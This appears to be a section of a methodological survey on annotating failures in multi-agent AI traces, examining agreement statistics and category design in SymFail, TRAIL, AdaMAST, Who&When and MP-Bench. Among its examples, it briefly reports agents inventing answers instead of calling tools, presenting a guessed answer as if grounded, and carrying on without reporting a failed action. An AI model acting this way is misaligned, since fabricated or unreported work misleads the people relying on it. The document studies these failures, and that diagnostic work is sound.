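The reported kappa of 0.622 for the primary category alone is suspect. Together with the reported pairwise agreement of 89.86%, it implies a chance agreement of 0.73, which is possible only if at least 84% of the initial primary labels were the same category. In the final annotation, the most common primary category covers 38% of traces. For the distribution to change that much, the reviewer would have had to replace a primary category on which all three initial records agreed in almost 200 traces. But only 100 final records differ from all three initial ones, so at least one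 of the published figures must be wrong. The scores for the four separate categories do not have this problem.

Publishing those scores is still unusual and useful. Fei and colleagues acknowledge that they give no agreement figures for individual patterns and that their pattern counts therefore contain an unknown amount of error. *Coherence Collapse* (2026), a study of coding agents, also found disagreement concentrated in one category. Its overall kappa was 0.68, but 15 of the 23 mismatches involved the category for incomplete or too narrow fixes.

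### The case for a vague boundary

Luan and colleagues call the boundary of C2 "the principal taxonomy-level ambiguity", citing C2's low kappa and the reviewer's corrections. The reviewer added 123 category labels that none of the three annotators had given, and 86 of them were for C2. In response, they wrote a rule that repetition counts as C2 only if it occurs after it is clear from the trace that the agent's current plan cannot succeed. A first failed action does not count, nor does one justified retry or a retry with new parameters. If the agent is blocked but does not repeat itself, the label is C3.

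One of the paper's examples suggests that the boundary is hard to draw. An agent had to find a route from the novelist Stephen King's home town to the nearest national park. It fetched King's Wikipedia page, asked Wikipedia for the page's coordinates, received none, and fetched the same page again. The final annotation gives C2 as the primary category and places the failure at the second fetch. A strict annotator could object that one failed query did not show that the plan was hopeless, and that the agent might have fetched the page again to look for the home town.

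C2 also combines two MAST modes that can occur separately, as they did in MetaGPT. *Sentry* (2026), a system that repairs agent failures during a run, uses four labels for a similar range of failures: repetition, stalled planning, excessive exploration, and stopping too early or too late. An annotator who thinks of C2 as a category for loops might not apply it to an agent that merely keeps planning. But merging cannot be the whole explanation, because C3, which combines two MAST modes and a group of other execution errors, has the highest kappa of the four categories.

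### The case for omission

The published figures make it possible to work out how often the annotators used C2. Rearranging the formula for kappa gives the chance agreement:

p_e = (p_o − κ) / (1 − κ) = (0.7923 − 0.374) / (1 − 0.374) ≈ 0.67

If annotators apply a yes/no label to a share p of traces, chance agreement under Fleiss' kappa is p² + (1 − p)², which equals 0.67 when p is 21% or 79%. The share for C2 can't be 79%, because the reviewer would then have had to remove the label from more than 200 traces to reach the final count, but the reviewer removed only 69 labels across all four categories. Annotators therefore marked C2 in about a fifth of the traces on average, while the final annotation has it in 288 of 536, or 54%.

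Part of this gap arose because the annotators marked different traces. In 202 of the 288, or 38% of the whole dataset, at least one annotator had given the label and the reviewer kept it. The reviewer added the label to the other 86. The low kappa comes from 167 traces on which the annotators disagreed. The reviewer's additions cannot explain it, because all three annotators had left C2 unmarked in those 86 traces, and the formula counts that as perfect agreement.

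The reviewer sided with whoever had marked C2 in at least 145 of those 167 split traces. A rate of 21% amounts to about 338 C2 labels from the three annotators together. Given 167 split traces, all three can have marked C2 in at most 57 others, so at most 224 traces had a C2 label from at least one annotator. The reviewer kept the label in 202, so they removed it from at most 22 of the split traces. If the annotators had been guessing at an unclear boundary, some would probably have marked too much and others too little, but by the reviewer's decisions, nearly all the mistakes were omissions.

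Omissions alone could produce a kappa this low. Suppose the reviewer was right about all 288 traces and the annotators never marked C2 where it didn't apply. Each annotator then found about 39% of the true cases on average. If they missed the rest at random, kappa would be about 0.23, even though all three understood the category. The actual score is higher, presumably because some loops were obvious to everyone.

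It's less clear why annotators would leave out so many cases of repetition. Trace length is unlikely to be the reason, since several of the paper's examples have 15 recorded events or fewer. Annotators may have stopped after recording what seemed to be the main problems. The final annotation averages 2.77 categories per trace, while the same calculation for all four categories gives about 2.3 for the annotators. C2 accounts for about two thirds of the difference. Repetition is easy to regard as a side effect when the agent has also broken an explicit instruction and invented its answer.

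The annotators may instead have noticed the repetition and judged that it did not qualify. That would mean they applied a stricter standard than the reviewer, which would be a problem with the codebook. But the new decision rule does not seem suited to that problem either. It mostly lists things that do not count as C2, so it should lead annotators to use the label less, whereas the reviewer used it far more than they had. There is also no evidence that the rule works. If the annotators had it from the start, they still reached a kappa of only 0.374, and if it was added later, nobody has measured agreement with it.

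Omission therefore deserves at least as much weight as the vague boundary. A simple check would be to show the annotators the repeated steps in the 86 traces. Those who had overlooked the steps or not bothered to record them would accept the label, while those with a stricter idea of C2 would object. A form that required a yes or no for every category might also reduce omissions, and it would take less work than revising the definitions again.

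### When the reviewer overruled everyone

The reviewer also changed labels on which the annotators had fully agreed. In 16 traces, all three had marked a task-constraint violation and the reviewer removed it. The three annotators' complete records were identical for 210 traces, and the reviewer altered the record for 23 of them.

| Initial records | Traces | Reviewer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| All three identical | 210 | Kept 187, wrote a new record for 23 |
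| Two identical, one different | 214 | Followed the majority in 124 and the minority in 48, wrote a new record for 42 |
| All different | 112 | Chose one of the three in 77, wrote a new record for 35 |

In total, 100 final records match none of the three initial ones. When two annotators agreed against a third, the reviewer rejected the majority's record in 90 of 214 traces, so a majority vote would have produced a substantially different dataset. If the reviewer was usually right, agreement among the three annotators was weak evidence that a record was correct. They had the same training, so they may have made the same mistakes.

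However, the reviewer's decision is not ground truth. Luan and colleagues did not have a second reviewer repeat the work, so nobody knows how often another reviewer would have made the same changes. The reviewer had some advantages, such as three sets of notes and evidence to compare, but reading a list of possible failures may make a person more willing to accept each one. In 79% of traces, the final set contains exactly the categories that at least one of the three annotators had marked. This could mean that the annotators rarely gave a false label, or that the reviewer rarely challenged one. A reviewer who leaned towards inclusion would also have added C2 too readily, which would weaken the case that annotators had omitted it. The reviewer removed a unanimous label 16 times, which is evidence against a simple bias of that kind, though all 16 removals concern C1.

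Counting votes can't easily resolve the dispute, because three people who followed the codebook literally could outvote a reviewer who understood the failure better, and the reverse is equally possible. Luan and colleagues released the initial labels, rationales and evidence, so other researchers can examine the overturned cases individually.

### Repairs as a test of the categories

If the labels identify what went wrong, they should help someone repair it. Luan and colleagues tested repairs with SymTrace, a logging system that records every response the agents receive from a language model or a tool. To replay a failed run, SymTrace restarts the framework and supplies the recorded responses up to a chosen step. The run then continues live from that step, with a repair instruction added.

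This control matters because agents often succeed or fail by luck. Luan and colleagues repeated 54 successful runs three times each, and 85 of the 162 new attempts failed. A rerun can also pass the benchmark's check without correcting the original fault. In one task, the agents had to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over a ten-year period, but they never obtained the weather records. On a rerun they gave the correct answer, 30%, but said they had relied on general historical patterns.

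The targeted method uses hand-written rules to detect signs of the four categories at each step, and a language model confirms or rejects each detection. The method intervenes at the first step with a high enough combined score, giving the agent the suspected categories, the evidence and an instruction to revise the step. With one attempt per run, this repaired 108 of the 536 failures (20.15%). The best rerun method, which started the task again up to three times, repaired 6.90%. Replaying from a random step with a general instruction to check the work repaired 3.73%.

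The experiment is good evidence that intervening at a suspicious step helps, but it provides little evidence about whether the four categories are the right ones. The repair method did not use the human labels. Its rule for C2 is much broader than the rule for annotators, since an agent can trigger it by requesting the same web address twice. The 20.15% therefore cannot show whether people apply C2 correctly or whether the reviewer was right to add it 86 times. Luan and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested the choice of step and the repair instruction together. An agent might change course after being told that it has already fetched a page, even if it is not told that this is called "repeated or stalled progress".

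*Sentry* comes closer to testing the labels themselves, because it uses them to choose which lessons from past repairs to show the agent. On a simulated shopping site, the average reward was 0.33 with randomly chosen lessons and 0.39 when the system chose lessons without using the diagnosis. It rose to 0.43 when the lessons matched the broad type of failure and to 0.50 when they also matched the detailed labels. The labels evidently contain information useful for repair. Neither study repeated the experiment with a rival taxonomy, which would be necessary to show that these labels are better than another set.

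A successful repair does not prove that the diagnosis was correct. *ReplayRCA* (2026) points out that the step at which an intervention works need not be the earliest cause of the failure. Some runs also recover without intervention. In *MASIF* (2026), replaying failed runs without correction rescued 42.1% of them in one configuration, and adding a repair brought no clear further benefit. Luan and colleagues did not replay their runs unchanged from the suspicious steps, so they cannot say how many of the 108 repaired runs would have recovered anyway, although the low success rate from random steps suggests that luck played a smaller part in their tasks. In the invoice example, reminding the agent that the database had reported further rows would probably correct the total, whether the reminder called the failure an unresolved runtime condition or an inconsistency between plan and outcome.

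## TRAIL: overlapping categories, and a test that changed only the vocabulary

SymFail's annotators assigned categories to whole runs. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) attached each error to a particular span, so annotators can disagree about where an error belongs as well as what to call it. Other researchers have since reread the traces and found careless labels, overlapping categories and no rule for deciding an error's location. In one experiment, the same annotators labelled the same TRAIL traces with two different sets of categories. Their labels were closer to the experts' judgements when they used the set that the experts had not used.

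### Twenty categories for 841 errors

TRAIL comes from Patronus AI, a company that sells tools for evaluating AI systems. It contains 148 traces and 841 labelled errors. In 117 traces, a manager agent and a search agent work on questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web research and several steps of reasoning. In the other 31, a single agent tries to fix bugs in real software projects. Deshpande and colleagues gave the coding agent extra restrictions, such as limits on output length, to provoke more errors.

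The taxonomy has 20 categories in three branches. Eight cover reasoning, including hallucinations, Tool Selection Errors and Formatting Errors. Eight cover system execution, including rate limits and timeouts, and four cover planning and coordination. For each error, annotators recorded the category, the span, the evidence, a description and the impact (low, medium or high). A span can have several errors, and 575 of the 1,987 spans have at least one.

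The invoice trace would be hard to label with these categories. Annotator A's diagnosis is close to Tool Output Misinterpretation, which covers unfounded assumptions about what a tool returned. But if the agent noticed the line about further rows and then lost track of it, the error would belong under Context Handling Failures, which is in a different branch. Annotator B would find no category for a missing check.

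### A review in place of an agreement test

Four annotators with experience in software engineering and log analysis labelled the traces, taking 30 to 40 minutes for each. Machine-learning researchers then checked the labels in four rounds. Deshpande and colleagues assessed agreement on a separate set of 63 traces. Reviewers changed 5.63% of the 444 spans in the coding traces and 5.31% of the 697 spans in the research traces. Deshpande and colleagues conclude that agreement was high but report no kappa.

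These percentages come from reviewers checking existing labels, which is an easier test than agreement between independent annotators. A reviewer will usually keep a label if it is defensible. Annotators A and B could review each other's labels for the invoice trace and change nothing.

Most spans also contain no error, and each of these that reviewers left empty lowers the percentage changed. The two figures together amount to about 62 changed spans out of 1,141. If errors were as common in these traces as in the main dataset, about 330 of the spans had one. If all the changes fell on those spans, reviewers changed almost one in five of them. The true share may be lower, since some changes probably added errors to empty spans, but the 5% figure still makes the annotations look more reliable than they are.

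The changes were concentrated in a few categories. Resource Abuse, the category for needlessly repeated tool calls, accounted for a third of them in the coding traces and 19% in the research traces. Some of these changes probably corrected slips, but the category's definition may also have contributed. It covers agents that call a tool "excessively due to memory issues", so annotators have to decide how many calls are excessive and infer a cause that the trace may not show. SymFail's least reliable category also concerned repetition.

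### Three defects in one dataset

Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, describe three problems with TRAIL's labels. The researchers all work for Deepchecks, which sells evaluation software, and their paper promotes the company's framework, which they test on TRAIL. They have some interest in faulting the labels, because every mismatch with a label lowers their framework's score. However, they print the disputed annotations, so readers can judge the examples themselves. They give only one detailed example of each problem, which does not show how common it is.

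Their example of overlapping categories is a span in which the model should have called the search agent but made up an answer instead. The span is labelled both Goal Deviation, for a system that "deviated from the task or the subtask", and Instruction Non-compliance, for one that failed to perform its task and did something else. This is a category fault, because the behaviour fits both definitions and rereading the span would not show which label is right. The designers could reserve Goal Deviation for departures from the agent's own plan and Instruction Non-compliance for breaches of an explicit instruction, but the one-line definitions do not make that distinction. The dataset therefore counts one failure twice here, and where annotators choose only one of the labels, their choice is arbitrary. The overlap also affects the branch totals, since Goal Deviation is a planning error and Instruction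 Non-compliance is a reasoning error.

In a second trace, the error labels are placed inconsistently. The agent repeatedly called page_down, a tool that takes no arguments, with an invalid argument. In two steps the Formatting Errors label is on the tool's span, and in the next two it is on the span of the model that wrote the call. The error and its category are the same in all four steps, but there is no rule for whether to mark the place where an error arises or the place where it takes effect. This is closest to a category fault, because neither choice breaks any rule and a better codebook would remove the inconsistency.

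Deshpande and colleagues did tell the LLM judges they tested on TRAIL to mark the last instance of Resource Abuse and the first instance of any other error. But even the first instance of a malformed call involves two spans, and this rule does not settle which one to mark. Li and colleagues' rule for workflow stages, which favours the point where the defect entered, would select the model's span every time. Without such a rule, a judge that consistently marked the model's span would get two of these four locations wrong.

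The remaining defect is an annotation error in a third trace, where an annotator applied Resource Abuse to a web search because the agent had supposedly repeated the same call with an empty search term. The agent searched twice, with different and meaningful queries. The first was too specific and found nothing, the error message recommended a less specific one, and the second succeeded. The annotator would presumably withdraw the label after rereading the two calls. The written justification also mentions a tool that expects no parameters, which describes page_down but not the web search, so the annotator may have confused the two.

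Annotators also missed errors. Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, reviewed TRAIL's labels by hand and found them "occasionally incomplete". Their LLM judges also flagged real errors that the annotators had not recorded. This team, most of whom work for the data company Snowflake, benefits from the finding too, because TRAIL's scoring counts any unrecorded error that a judge flags as a false alarm. Still, two teams using different methods found mistakes in the labels, and omissions are plausible in traces this long.

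### Overlap among the most common labels

Formatting Errors and Instruction Non-compliance together make up 353 of the 841 errors (42%), but the two categories overlap. In one trace that received a perfect overall score, the only labelled error is a missing formatting tag, which the annotators called Instruction Non-compliance. *Agentic CLEAR* (2026), a method for automatically finding recurring problems in agent traces, matches its issues to TRAIL's categories and treats missing formatting tags as a full match for Formatting Errors but only a partial match for Instruction Non-compliance. Both labels are reasonable because the agent had been told to use a particular format. The combined total is therefore more trustworthy than the split between the two categories.

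A new scheme does not necessarily remove such overlaps. Jia and colleagues criticise fixed taxonomies because they classify symptoms, and they re-sorted TRAIL's errors in the GAIA traces by which part of the agent's work had broken down. Their six dimensions include the quality of the plan, the choice of tools and the logical consistency of the steps. Two annotators independently assigned each error to one or more dimensions, and a third checked the result. After this check, the 281 errors in the test half of the data had 570 assignments, about two per error. Allowing several labels avoids a forced choice, but a developer deciding what to repair first still has to judge which label matters most.

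Some evidence suggests that failure modes are harder to label than other properties of the same runs. In *ATBench* (2026), a benchmark of unsafe agent behaviour, three graduate students classified 50 runs by the source of the risk, the failure mode and the resulting harm. They matched the benchmark's final labels 85% of the time on source and on harm, but only 67% on failure mode. General carelessness cannot easily explain this gap, since the same people read the same runs. But the three questions differ in many ways, so the comparison does not show why failure modes were harder. A better test would keep the question the same and change only the categories.

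### One panel, two vocabularies

Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them*. Several of them helped create MAST. Their new system, AdaMAST, uses language models to write a separate failure taxonomy for each agent system from that system's traces. Each failure mode, which they call a code, has a name, a description and a pattern of evidence to look for. AdaMAST groups the codes by where a developer would intervene: in the software around the agents, in one agent's role, or in the agents' knowledge of the task.

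The experiment used TRAIL's 117 research traces and proceeded as follows:

1. AdaMAST produced 29 codes from traces, without access to the experts' labels.
2. Four models (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro) labelled the traces with TRAIL's 20 categories.
3. The same models, with the same prompts, labelled the traces with the 29 induced codes.
4. The researchers grouped the panel's labels and the experts' labels into three broad areas: reasoning, planning and system.
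5. They calculated kappa between the panel and the experts for each vocabulary.

Kappa was 0.516 with TRAIL's categories and 0.682 with the induced codes.

This design helps show whether the annotators or the categories are at fault. The annotators, traces and prompts stayed the same and only the vocabulary changed, whereas several things changed at once between MAST's agreement rounds. If careless reading alone had caused the 0.516, the panel should have done equally badly with the other vocabulary. Mistakes in the expert labels, such as the unfounded Resource Abuse label, do not readily explain the gap either, because both vocabularies were tested against the same expert labels.

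The direction of the result is also surprising. The experts had used TRAIL's categories, so the panel should have matched the experts' labels more easily with those categories than with any others. One explanation is that TRAIL's written definitions are a poor guide to how the experts applied the categories. For example, confusing Goal Deviation with Instruction Non-compliance would lower the score even at the level of broad areas, because the two categories belong to different areas.

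The induced codes may have done better because of fuller descriptions rather than better boundaries. TRAIL's published definitions are mostly a few words long, and the category for hallucinations in text has none beyond its name. MAST's automated judge also improved when given worked examples as extra guidance. Giving TRAIL's 20 categories equally detailed descriptions would show how much of the gap comes from the boundaries, though either cause would lie in the codebook rather than the panel.

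### How far the comparison goes

A panel needs a rule for combining its members' labels, and this rule has a large effect on the result. The 0.682 counts a label if any one of the four models gave it. Cemri and colleagues also report stricter thresholds for the induced codes:

| Panel using the induced codes | At least 1 of 4 | At least 2 of 4 | At least 3 of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four different models | 0.682 | 0.500 | 0.307 |
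| Four copies of GPT-5.4 | 0.625 | 0.630 | 0.563 |
| Four different models that had to cite spans and discussed their labels | 0.761 | 0.725 | 0.645 |

Cemri and colleagues do not state which vote threshold produced the 0.516 for TRAIL's categories. If one vote was enough in both conditions, the induced codes have a clear advantage, since 0.516 is well below the 95% confidence interval for their score of 0.682 (0.608 to 0.754). If the 0.516 required two votes, the corresponding score for the induced codes is 0.500 and the advantage disappears. A common threshold of one vote is more likely, because Cemri and colleagues describe the comparison as matched, but the conclusion that the induced codes do better depends on that assumption.

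The grouping into three areas hides many disagreements. If a panel always confused Formatting Errors with Instruction Non-compliance, its agreement score would not drop, because both are reasoning errors. When Cemri and colleagues compared the panel's labels with the experts' across TRAIL's 20 categories, kappa was only about 0.34. The induced codes may have helped the models recognise the broad kind of failure, but the experiment does not show that they helped the models make the finer distinctions that a repair may depend on.

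Before the induced codes could be compared with the experts' labels, a judge model also had to match each code to the closest TRAIL category. It found a clear counterpart for 28 of the 29, but some of its choices are questionable. For example, it matched a code for incorrect tool selection by the orchestrating agent to Task Orchestration, a planning category, although TRAIL lists Tool Selection Errors under reasoning. If the researchers used this match to assign areas, every error with that code counted as a planning failure. Mistakes like this could have raised or lowered the 0.682, and repeating the matching with another judge would show by how much.

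It is also unclear whether human annotators would benefit in the same way, since their shared habits may make up for short definitions, as with MAST. The induced vocabulary also had an advantage, because AdaMAST wrote it for this research system, while TRAIL's categories had to cover coding agents as well. The researchers who designed the comparison also built the winning taxonomy. The result is good evidence that the choice of vocabulary can change agreement substantially, but weaker evidence that the induced vocabulary is better for general use.

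The table also provides some evidence on whether panels of language models agree because they share habits. With one vote required, the mixed panel scored higher than four copies of GPT-5.4, 0.682 against 0.625. Cemri and colleagues infer that, at this threshold, the match with the experts comes from the codes and not from labelling habits within one model family. But the copies scored higher when two or three votes were required. Cemri and colleagues add that the confidence intervals overlap at these higher thresholds, which is true for two votes but not for three, where the intervals are 0.236 to 0.380 for the mixed panel and 0.485 to 0.640 for the copies. A likely reason for the reversal is that copies of one model tend to notice the same failures, so a stricter threshold removes few of their labels. Different models notice different failures, which raises the mixed panel's score when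 one vote is enough but lowers it when three are needed. The comparison is therefore better evidence of how the models' labels combine than of the quality of the codes.

### Agreement among models as an acceptance test

AdaMAST also uses agreement to decide when a taxonomy is ready. Four LLM annotators look for errors in five traces set aside for this purpose. They first compile a shared list of the errors that at least two of them support, then assign each error to one of the three groups and to a specific code. They can discuss disputed codes for up to two rounds. AdaMAST accepts the taxonomy if the average pairwise kappa for the three groups is at least 0.75 and a separate measure of coverage is at least 0.70. Otherwise it merges, adds or relabels codes and tries again with five more traces, for up to five rounds. The annotators carry a growing list of decision rules and examples from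 one round to the next.

The procedure resembles MAST's agreement rounds with models in place of people, and its samples are just as small. Stopping at the first success also favours lucky rounds. A mediocre taxonomy with a 30% chance of passing any one round would have an 83% chance of passing at least one of five, even if it never improved. Two codes in the same group could also be indistinguishable without lowering the kappa that decides acceptance. The test is easier still because the annotators agree on a list of errors beforehand, so they don't have to decide independently what went wrong.

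Cemri and colleagues write that passing the test shows a taxonomy to be "consistently applicable" but "does not certify that its codes are correct", so they used TRAIL's expert labels as an external check. After the models had discussed their labels, their pairwise kappas on individual categories ranged from 0.59 to 0.79, while each model's kappa with the experts was between 0.30 and 0.33. Some of this gap must come from the translation into TRAIL's categories and from errors in the expert labels, but a team that looked only at agreement among the models would have been far too confident.

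*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models tend to make the same mistakes on other tasks too, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. Two of the four models in the TRAIL panel came from OpenAI. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the effect on a task in which nine models from seven families judged how two sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. The majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have agreed on a wrong answer.

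Kohli converts the average correlation between the models' errors, φ, into an equivalent number of independent votes with the formula k / (1 + (k − 1)φ), where k is the number of models. With φ = 0.39, nine models are equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and four would be equivalent to about 1.8. This is only a rough guide for failure labels, because nobody has measured the correlation for them. Still, four models that agree on a category should probably count as closer to two opinions than to four.

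### Different codes for different systems

AdaMAST's taxonomies for different domains shared few codes, which suggests that agent failures vary by domain. Cemri and colleagues compared the taxonomies it produced for six domains, including competitive programming, mathematics and a simulated marketplace. They used the Jaccard index, which divides the number of codes that two taxonomies share by the number that appear in either. The average was 0.14, which is about the overlap between two taxonomies of 16 codes each that share four. When the researchers reduced the codes to a fixed set of general problems, such as looping and running out of context, the average rose to 0.50.

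Cemri and colleagues conclude that no general list can replace codes derived from the system itself. Some of their examples support this, since violating a physical law is a plausible error in a science question but an unlikely one in a price negotiation. But the low overlap could also come from the method, which might produce different codes each time it runs. Comparing two taxonomies induced independently from the same domain would provide a baseline. If their overlap were also low, the 0.14 would be weak evidence of how much failures differ between domains.

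The practical advantage of specific codes is also uncertain. In one experiment, a coding agent solved 25 of 50 tasks without pausing to check its work. When it paused at fixed points to do so before submitting, it solved 30 by reflecting in its own words, 34 by checking for MAST's 14 failure modes, and 35 by using codes induced for coding tasks. In another coding system, the induced codes led to successful repairs in 70.7% of 150 sessions and MAST's modes in 67.3%, a difference of five sessions. A list of named failures seems to have helped these agents, but the choice of list made much less difference.

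## Who&When and MP-Bench: disagreement about which step caused a failure

TRAIL's annotators recorded every error they found, nearly six per trace, but a developer still has to decide which error made the run fail. Failure attribution means identifying the agent responsible for a failed run and the decisive step, which is the step that caused the failure. Annotators choose from the agents and numbered steps in the trace, so they can't confuse one failure mode with another. They still disagree, partly because correcting any one of several steps would often have been enough to prevent the failure.

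### One agent and one step

Who&When, the first benchmark for this task, appeared in May 2025 and contains 184 failed runs on research and web tasks. In 126 of them, software assembled a team of agents for the task, and the logs have at most ten steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs specialised agents such as a web browser and a file reader. Their logs have up to 130 steps.

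The definition of a decisive step is counterfactual. Let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ failed and 0 if it succeeded, and let τ_i be the run that would have followed if the agent acting at step i had acted correctly. Step i is a decisive error if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ_i) = 0. If several steps qualify, the earliest one is the correct answer.

Three experts applied this definition by reading the logs, without rerunning anything. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the experts' guidelines, which tell annotators to choose a single agent first and to "allow for some subjectivity". If several agents made mistakes, annotators pick the one whose mistake was most serious. If no agent made an obvious mistake, they must still name one. They then choose the first step where that agent went wrong.

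An annotator can follow these guidelines exactly and still choose the wrong step under the definition. The correct step is the earliest decisive error by any agent, but the guidelines direct annotators to the agent most at fault and then to that agent's first mistake, which may have been harmless.

The experts divided the traces among themselves, so each trace initially had one annotator. They flagged between 15% and 30% of their labels as uncertain. When they voted on each other's uncertain cases, roughly a dozen per annotator, they disagreed on between 9% and 50% of them, depending on who was judging whose labels. They then discussed these cases until everyone was persuaded, and reviewed one another's work. Nobody labelled the confident cases a second time without seeing the first label, so there is no agreement score for the whole dataset.

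### Three errors, each of which could have been corrected

Suppose that three agents share the work on the March invoices, and the database again returns only 40 of the 52 rows at first.

- At step 2, the planner wrongly assumes that one query returns every row. It therefore asks for a list of invoices, although the database could have computed the total itself.
- At step 5, the data agent sees that there are more rows and requests the second page. The call times out, and the agent carries on with forty rows instead of trying again.
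- At step 8, the reviewer approves the sum without comparing the number of rows with the invoice count, which it has in front of it.

The total would have been right if the planner had requested a computed sum, if the data agent had repeated the call, or if the reviewer had counted, so all three steps meet the counterfactual condition. An annotator who must choose the most serious mistake might blame the data agent, which had information showing that rows were missing. Another might blame the reviewer, whose only job was to catch such errors. If annotators were equally likely to choose any of the three steps, two of them would agree only a third of the time, even if both had read the trace correctly and found every error.

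Always choosing the earliest decisive error would remove this disagreement by selecting step 2. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adopts that rule, while acknowledging that several steps in a failed run may meet the condition. It chooses the earliest by convention, because the benchmarks do. The resulting label omits the two later errors. The rule also leaves open how far back to look, since the planner may have made its assumption because of a badly written prompt. Accident investigators have the same difficulty deciding where to stop looking for causes.

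The condition is also less clear-cut than the formula suggests, because agents succeed or fail partly by luck. A corrected run might succeed in six attempts out of ten, but the definition allows only success or failure, and annotators who only read the log have to imagine which would happen.

### A second reading of the Who&When labels

Ma and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, reread 29 of the Magentic-One runs and considered the label uncertain in 14. They gave three reasons, and some runs had more than one. In nine runs, the agents had made several separate attempts at the task, each with its own possible errors. In five, two agents shared the blame. In seven, Ma and colleagues found no clear error at the labelled step.

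One run contains four attempts. In the first, the browsing agent failed to scroll to the bottom of a page as instructed, and this is the labelled error. In the second, the orchestrator told the browsing agent to click a control that did not exist, and the browsing agent clicked an unrelated one without reporting the problem. In another run, a tool failed to return text from an image, the orchestrator did not check the result, and the browsing agent guessed the answer. As in the invoice example, each run contains several errors, and more careful reading would not reduce them to one.

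Ma and colleagues suggest that the seven labels with no clear error behind them arose because annotators interpreted the runs differently. The guidelines could also explain these labels, because they required annotators to name an agent even if none had made an obvious mistake. That may have happened here. According to the case notes, five of the seven runs ended when a content filter blocked a call to the language model, and the other two ran out of permitted rounds. A "no agent at fault" label might have prevented some of these doubtful answers.

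Uncertain labels also affect how well automated methods appear to perform. OpenAI's GPT-5 matched the labelled step in 53% of the runs with certain labels and 7% of those with uncertain ones. For the older GPT-4o, the figures were 44% and 24%. The groups contain only 15 and 14 runs, and a run with four attempts is harder to analyse even if its label is right. Ma and colleagues also had a reason to look for doubtful labels, because their paper proposes testing repairs as an alternative to labelling.

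Ma and colleagues' method splits a run into attempts, proposes an error in each, changes the orchestrator's plan or message at that point, and reruns the system three times. They count a proposed error as confirmed if at least two reruns succeed. On the tasks from the runs they had reread, 16 of 99 interventions confirmed the proposed error and 21 refuted it. Another 57 were inconclusive, often because the agents could not carry out the new instruction. They report that different interventions could each repair the same failure. This is direct evidence that some runs have more than one decisive step, but it does not show which of the original labels were wrong. The published logs lacked the information needed to replay them, so they had to produce new runs.

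### Marking every mistaken step

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) dropped the requirement to choose a single step. Its dataset, MP-Bench, has 289 runs from the same two kinds of system as Who&When. Three engineers, each with at least five years' experience in AI, labelled every run independently and did not discuss their answers afterwards. They marked each step as correct or incorrect and, for each incorrect step, explained what was wrong and what the agent should have done.

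Of the steps marked as failures, all three annotators marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%. In and colleagues conclude that attribution depends heavily on the annotator's perspective. They want benchmarks to preserve the differences between annotators, as perspectivists do for more subjective tasks such as detecting hate speech.

The three percentages add up to 100, apart from rounding, so they leave out the steps that nobody marked, where all three annotators agreed that nothing was wrong. The average run lengths imply about 6,500 steps, but In and colleagues do not report how many of them had a mark.

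We can still work out what the figures imply for whole traces. On a step with one or two marks, one of the three pairs of annotators agrees, so agreement on the marked steps is 0.162 + (0.278 + 0.561)/3, or about 0.44. Each annotator marked 53% of these steps on average. The rest depends on the share of all steps that had at least one mark:

| Steps marked by anyone | Pairwise agreement over all steps | Fleiss' κ |
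|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94% | 0.45 |
| 20% | 89% | 0.41 |
| 50% | 72% | 0.29 |

The choice of denominator therefore makes the annotators look further apart in the published percentages than they were over whole traces, but the disagreement is real. Including the unmarked steps raises kappa only a little, because kappa discounts agreement expected by chance. Kappa could not have exceeded 0.48, however few steps had marks.

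It is less certain that the disagreement reflects differences in perspective. One analyst in an example from In and colleagues expects the agents to search the web first, while another is content for them to start by writing code. They disagree about what a good run looks like, and both views are reasonable. But the instructions also told annotators to mark every occurrence of a repeated error. Suppose an agent makes the same mistake six times, and one annotator marks all six while the other two mark only the first. The first step then gets three marks and the others get one each, although all three annotators agree about what went wrong. Such omissions probably lowered agreement on repetition in SymFail, and they could account for many of the steps that only one MP-Bench annotator marked.

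The written explanations could help separate differences in perspective from omissions. If one annotator describes a better action that another would reject, they differ in perspective. If an annotator who left a step blank accepts the other's explanation on reading it, the blank was an omission. In and colleagues instead had a language model merge the explanations for each step into a single summary, which they used to assess the reasoning of automated systems. The summary does not show which annotator held which view.

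### Scoring a system against several annotators

MP-Bench, by In and colleagues, uses a ranking of steps as the correct answer, ordered by consensus rate, the share of annotators who marked each step. They run a language model three times on the same trace, rank the steps it names in the same way, and compare the two rankings using normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG).

nDCG gives each step a value based on its consensus rate and divides that value by log₂(r + 1), where r is the step's position in the system's ranking. The score is the sum of the results divided by the same sum for a perfect ranking. Suppose all three annotators marked step 5 of the invoice run, two marked step 2 and one marked step 8. The steps are worth 3, 2 and 1 points, and a perfect ranking scores 3/1 + 2/1.58 + 1/2 = 4.76. A system that ranks them 8, 5, 2 scores 1/1 + 3/1.58 + 2/2 = 3.89, so its nDCG is 0.82.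 If step 5 were the only accepted answer, the system would score 0 for putting step 8 first.

The measure gives credit for every step that somebody marked, but more for steps that more annotators marked. An alternative version with exponential values favours the majority's choices even more. In and colleagues treat steps with one mark as a lower priority for repair, but a lone annotator may have noticed something that the others missed, as SymFail's reviewer often decided.

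On the Magentic-One runs, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 0.44 with exponential values, while random answers scored 0.13. On the shorter runs, it scored 0.79 and random answers scored 0.31. Models had done little better than chance at finding the decisive step in Who&When. In and colleagues infer that the earlier results came from the assumption of a single correct answer rather than from weakness in the models.

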